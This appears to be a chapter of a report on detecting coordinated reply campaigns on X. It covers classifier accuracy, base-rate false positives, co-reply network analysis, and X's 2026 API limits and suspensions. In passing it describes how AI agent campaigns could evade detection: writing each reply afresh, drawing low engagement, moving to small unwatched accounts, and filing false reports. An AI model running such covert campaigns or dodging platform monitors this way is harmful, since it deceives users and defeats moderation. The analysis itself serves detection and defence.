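The training data for the tweet classifier matched 3,866 attacked tweets with an equal number of later tweets by the same people, so the classifier could not use the author's fame to tell them apart. The classifier uses 99 features. Three are the tweet's counts of replies, retweets and likes. The other 96 summarise eight attributes of the replies, including how many likes they got, how many links they contained, how soon they arrived and how closely they resembled one another. Software compared the replies' meaning as well as their wording, so two replies could count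 as similar even if they shared few words.

The tweet classifier has an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.88, so a randomly chosen attacked tweet has an 88% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen comparison tweet. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would have an AUC of 1.

The account classifier uses 76 features, four from an account's profile and 72 from its replies, and has an AUC of 0.97. The most useful feature is how closely an account's replies resemble other people's replies to the same tweets. The operations' accounts tended to be new, with a median age of about four months, compared with two years for ordinary repliers.

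The tweet classifier did poorly on campaigns it had not been trained on. Pote and colleagues trained it on one campaign or group of campaigns at a time and tested it on the others, using F1, a score that combines the share of attacked tweets it finds with how often its flags are right. Because about half the tweets were attacked, flagging every tweet would have scored about 0.67. The classifier beat that in only three of the 30 cross-campaign tests. The account classifier transferred well except when trained on the Serbian campaign, scoring above 0.8 in 21 of 25 tests.

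### How many flagged accounts are innocent

Because AUC does not depend on how rare the operation's accounts are, a detector with a high AUC can still make many false accusations. Among the 881,918 accounts that replied to attacked tweets, 7,670 (0.87%) belonged to operations. A detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag about 6,900 operation accounts and 43,700 others, so only about 14% of the flagged accounts would belong to an operation.

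Pote and colleagues got a much better result when they tested their account classifier on the real mix of accounts. It found 72% of the operations' accounts, and 70% of its flags were correct. That implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.27%:

| | Assumed detector | Account classifier on the real mix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operation accounts flagged | 6,903 | about 5,500 |
| Ordinary users flagged | 43,712 | about 2,400 |
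| Flagged accounts that belong to an operation | 14% | 70% |

But this test covered only people who had replied to tweets already known to be under attack, where an operation's accounts are usually more common than elsewhere. Hudson Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024) argue in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* that these accounts make up a very small share of most conversations, much smaller than most earlier detection methods assume. If one account in 10,000 belonged to an operation and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, fewer than 3% of the accounts it flagged would belong to one.

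The tweet classifier has the same problem. In a test where half the tweets were under attack, it flagged 87% of the attacked tweets but also roughly a third of the others. If only one tweet in 100 were under attack, fewer than 3% of the tweets it flagged would be attacked ones.

These error rates are tolerable if the classifiers only decide which cases a person checks first, but far too high for automatic suspensions. Pote and colleagues recommend human verification, partly because activists who organise among themselves may use the same tactic. Reviewers also need to know which networks matter most, but Di Marco and colleagues point out that researchers have put much more work into detecting coordination than into measuring its influence.

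### Prominent accounts as sensors

Pote and colleagues suggest monitoring prominent targets to detect reply campaigns. Since journalists, officials and news organisations attracted many of the known attacks, a platform could run the tweet classifier on their threads and then examine the accounts that replied to flagged posts. Checking what else those accounts had replied to might reveal much smaller targets.

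Sensors detect a campaign only if it replies to the accounts they watch, and an agent that learns from how many people its replies reach might move to smaller accounts. For example, if a campaign's 200 accounts sent 20,000 replies and 30% went to watched accounts, the sensors would record an average of 30 replies per campaign account, enough to compare the accounts' behaviour. If only 1% went to watched accounts, they would record an average of one.

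The tweet classifier would not help much in small threads, either. Every tweet in its training data had at least five replies, and a thread with two replies has only one pair of replies to compare. Sampling small accounts at random would show whether a campaign had moved to them, but a small sample would catch few of the campaign's replies.

A platform can avoid this problem by starting with the repliers, because it has a record of every post each account has replied to. Outsiders have to pay for X's data post by post, and X's *Developer Policy* bars them from using its programming interface to publish findings about rule-breaking behaviour without written permission. Pote and colleagues say changes to X's data-sharing policies prevented them from testing their classifiers on live conversations.

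### What remains when a model writes each reply afresh

Some older networks could be detected because their accounts posted identical sentences. A language model that writes each reply afresh removes that clue, but the replies may still be similar in meaning. In the 50-agent simulation described earlier, campaign agents' posts resembled one another much more than organic users' posts did. Those agents were all promoting the same hashtag, so replies tailored to different conversations might resemble one another less. Genuine supporters of a candidate also make similar points, so searching for similar meaning could produce more false alarms.

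The tweet classifier relies most on engagement, which may make it less reliable for detecting AI campaigns. The operations it was trained on got about twice as many retweets per reply as ordinary users, perhaps because their accounts boosted one another. The 686-account network that used a language model in 2024 got far fewer than either. A classifier trained on the older campaigns might therefore treat a low retweet count as evidence that no attack was under way.

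Shared targets and timing don't depend on wording. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, build on a model of scientific collaboration. Two scientists who write a paper alone probably work closely together, while two of a paper's 500 authors may never have met. Applied to replies, the evidence that two accounts are connected is

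evidence = the sum of 1 ÷ (*n* − 1) over all the posts both accounts answered

where *n* is the number of accounts that answered each post. If 4,000 accounts answered a celebrity's post, two accounts that both did so add only 0.00025 to their score. If 20 accounts answered a local politician's post, the same coincidence adds 0.053, about 210 times as much.

If a campaign moved to smaller accounts, its members would reply to the same posts less often, but each shared post would be stronger evidence of coordination. Two campaign accounts that each answer 100 posts at random from a pool of 1,000 celebrity posts share ten on average. If they choose from 100,000 posts by smaller accounts, they share an average of 0.1, but each shared post counts for so much more that the average evidence per pair roughly doubles, from 0.0025 to 0.0053. About 90% of pairs would share nothing, yet in a campaign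 of 200 accounts, each would still share a post with about 19 others. An analyst who had every reply could use those links to find the network, but an analyst who had only the replies to celebrities would miss them.

Iannucci and colleagues also give more weight to matching actions that happen close together in time, and count repeated matches over longer periods. Many earlier methods look for matches within a fixed window, such as six hours, and can miss campaigns that run at a different pace. Their method keeps replies, hashtags, links and other kinds of action in separate layers. If an analyst merges them, accounts' many irrelevant actions can bury the few they share. The new method outperformed earlier ones on several datasets of coordinated activity.

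Timing may be less informative if each agent reads its own feed and answers posts as they appear. Fans of the same politician also answer the same posts at about the same time. Shared targets and timing can show that accounts behave alike, but an investigator needs other evidence that one operator runs them.

### Closing X's programming interface to unsolicited replies

On 23 February 2026, X stopped most software from posting unsolicited replies through its API, the interface that lets outside programs use the platform. According to Cubbins (2026), this software may now reply only if the post's author has mentioned the replying account or quoted one of its posts. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, called this closing "the front door". In April, X also removed follows, likes and quote posts from the API plans covered by the reply restriction, according to its developer changelog.

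The limit applies to replies to accounts of any size, but popular accounts probably benefit most, because scripts formerly replied to popular posts within seconds. Customers on X's Enterprise plan and approved public-utility apps are exempt. A well-funded operator could in principle buy Enterprise access, although X's *Automation rules* (2026) still forbid replies based on keyword searches alone.

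Some people who write their own replies can no longer post all of them through their social media management service. Ordinal, one such service, tells customers that they can use it to comment from an X account only if the account wrote the post, the post's author tagged the account, or the post quotes one of the account's own posts. Customers can still comment directly on X, but a newsroom or charity that manages several accounts from one dashboard has to do more work by hand.

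An agent that controls a web browser or a phone does not need the API. X forbids scripting its website but must detect the scripts to enforce the rule. In February, according to PiunikaWeb, Bier warned that X might suspend an account, and any associated accounts, if no human was tapping the screen. In early April X was suspending 208 bots a minute, according to Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026). X also suspended people's private alternate accounts, including ones they used to follow adult content, according to Developments Today's *X is suspending bots at scale*, which summarises a WIRED report. The accounts of people who rarely post and hide their identity can look much like inactive bots.

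### The removal of 42,000 reply accounts

Five months after closing the API to most automated replies, X announced that it had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. Bier said that engaging with users through AI "without a human in the loop" ran counter to X's mission, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). The API limit had clearly not been enough, since so many accounts were still automating replies. At April's rate of suspensions, X would have suspended 42,000 accounts in less than three and a half hours.

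Bier said most of the accounts posted about artificial intelligence to build an audience and attract paid promotion offers from AI companies, in posts collected in Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*. Bier added that 99.99% of spam on X has an economic motive. LBC reports that X suspended 800 million accounts in one year. If Bier's percentage applied to those accounts, 80,000 of them would have had no economic motive, enough for more than 100 networks the size of the 686-account one.

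The announcement omitted how X had identified the accounts, how many replies they had sent, whom they had replied to and the error rate. At least one user reported a wrongful spam notice during the crackdown and got the account back about 12 hours after requesting a review. If each of the 42,000 accounts sent only ten replies, X has 420,000 recent examples of whom automated accounts reply to. Without naming anyone, X could publish the recipients' follower counts alongside those of people whose posts the accounts had seen but not answered. This comparison would be useful even though commercial spammers may choose targets differently from political campaigns.

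Bier also described a spammer who had changed methods 40 times in six months. X now takes 12 to 18 hours to block a new method. If X had always been that fast, the spammer's methods would have worked for a total of 20 to 30 days out of about 180. Faster blocking reduces the damage but also lets the spammer learn sooner what X can detect.

In August, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Only 200 were posting about American AI and energy policy, and X didn't say what the others posted about, according to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, calls this X's first public takedown in years and argues that political attacks on such research have weakened the collective ability to understand foreign influence.

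### Payments, ranking and labels

X has also tried to make reply spam less profitable. In January 2026 it cut off apps that paid users to post. Bier blamed these apps for a "tremendous amount" of reply spam, according to ForkLog. In July X began using its chatbot Grok to remove accounts from its revenue-sharing programme for soliciting engagement, according to *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026). People who earned money from the apps lost that income, and Grok could mistakenly remove creators who ask their readers genuine questions.

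A state-backed campaign doesn't need money from X, so these measures would hardly deter it. They might even help it a little. If half the replies under the celebrity's post in the earlier example were commercial spam and X removed them, a randomly placed reply would reach 1,000 people instead of 500.

Ranking limits a reply's reach without deleting it. X already places replies from unverified strangers last, and an additional AI score can demote replies in threads that involve large accounts. This works best in crowded threads, where few readers scroll to the bottom. In a thread with four replies, readers will probably see the last one anyway, so ranking offers little protection to small accounts. It is also unfair to genuine users who don't pay for verification, because their replies appear below those of paying strangers, including any who are part of a campaign.

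X requires automated accounts to carry a label, name their operator and link to an account run by a human. Bots created through one of X's newer services get an "Automated by @owner" label automatically, according to X's *Manage bot accounts with the Chat API*. The requirement puts little burden on honest operators, and X's *About automated account labels* gives vaccine-appointment finders and disaster warnings as examples of useful bots. A deceptive campaign will not label its accounts voluntarily, but the rule lets X suspend an unlabelled bot for hiding its automation without judging its politics. The requirement does not cover people who copy a model's replies and post them by hand.

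### What targets can do

A target on X can restrict replies, for example to accounts it follows or to its paying subscribers, as AIsa explains in its guide to posting on X. This blocks campaign accounts that don't qualify, but it also blocks readers with corrections, sources with tips and constituents with complaints. Limiting replies to verified accounts excludes fewer people, but a campaign can pay for verification. It makes sense to use these restrictions only on posts that are under attack and lift them afterwards.

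Hiding replies one at a time affects fewer genuine users but takes longer. X forbids hiding replies automatically, so someone must do it by hand. At five seconds each, hiding 1,000 replies would take about 83 minutes, and the largest state-backed attacks involved more replies than that. A journalist or politician with staff may be able to keep up, but most people cannot.

Checking before resharing matters most for prominent targets, because their reshares can add so many viewers. A journalist who receives a video with a broadcaster's logo should look for it on the broadcaster's own website and ask whether other newsrooms have received it. Even a sarcastic reshare spreads the claim, as John Carney's did. The check takes a few minutes and will occasionally delay a genuine story.

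An account's age is a poor test on its own. Half of the operations' accounts in Pote and colleagues' data were more than four months old, and many new accounts belong to people who have just joined. Follower counts can mislead too, since the operations' accounts had a median of 282 followers, compared with 114 for ordinary repliers.

Newsrooms can recognise a campaign sooner if they share reports, because each one may see only a small part of it. Suppose 30 accounts each reply once to five of 20 newsrooms. Each newsroom gets seven or eight replies from strangers who never write again, which looks ordinary. A shared list would show that each of the 30 accounts approached five newsrooms. The list should record each account's name, the text, the time and a link, with a screenshot in case the reply disappears. Newsrooms should treat the entries as leads to check, since a worried reader might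 also contact five newsrooms about the same story. Fact-checkers in Croatia, Serbia and Montenegro protected themselves from Operation Overload by informally sharing information in this way.

Someone with 800 followers has no such network, and would be harder to protect if agents moved to smaller accounts. After the July removal, one X user suggested crowdsourcing reports of automated replies. Owners of small accounts could then pool evidence of a campaign that none of them could recognise alone. But agents can also file false reports, as they did in one simulation to get their competitors removed. A platform should therefore use a cluster of reports as a reason to examine the accounts, and base any suspension on what it finds.
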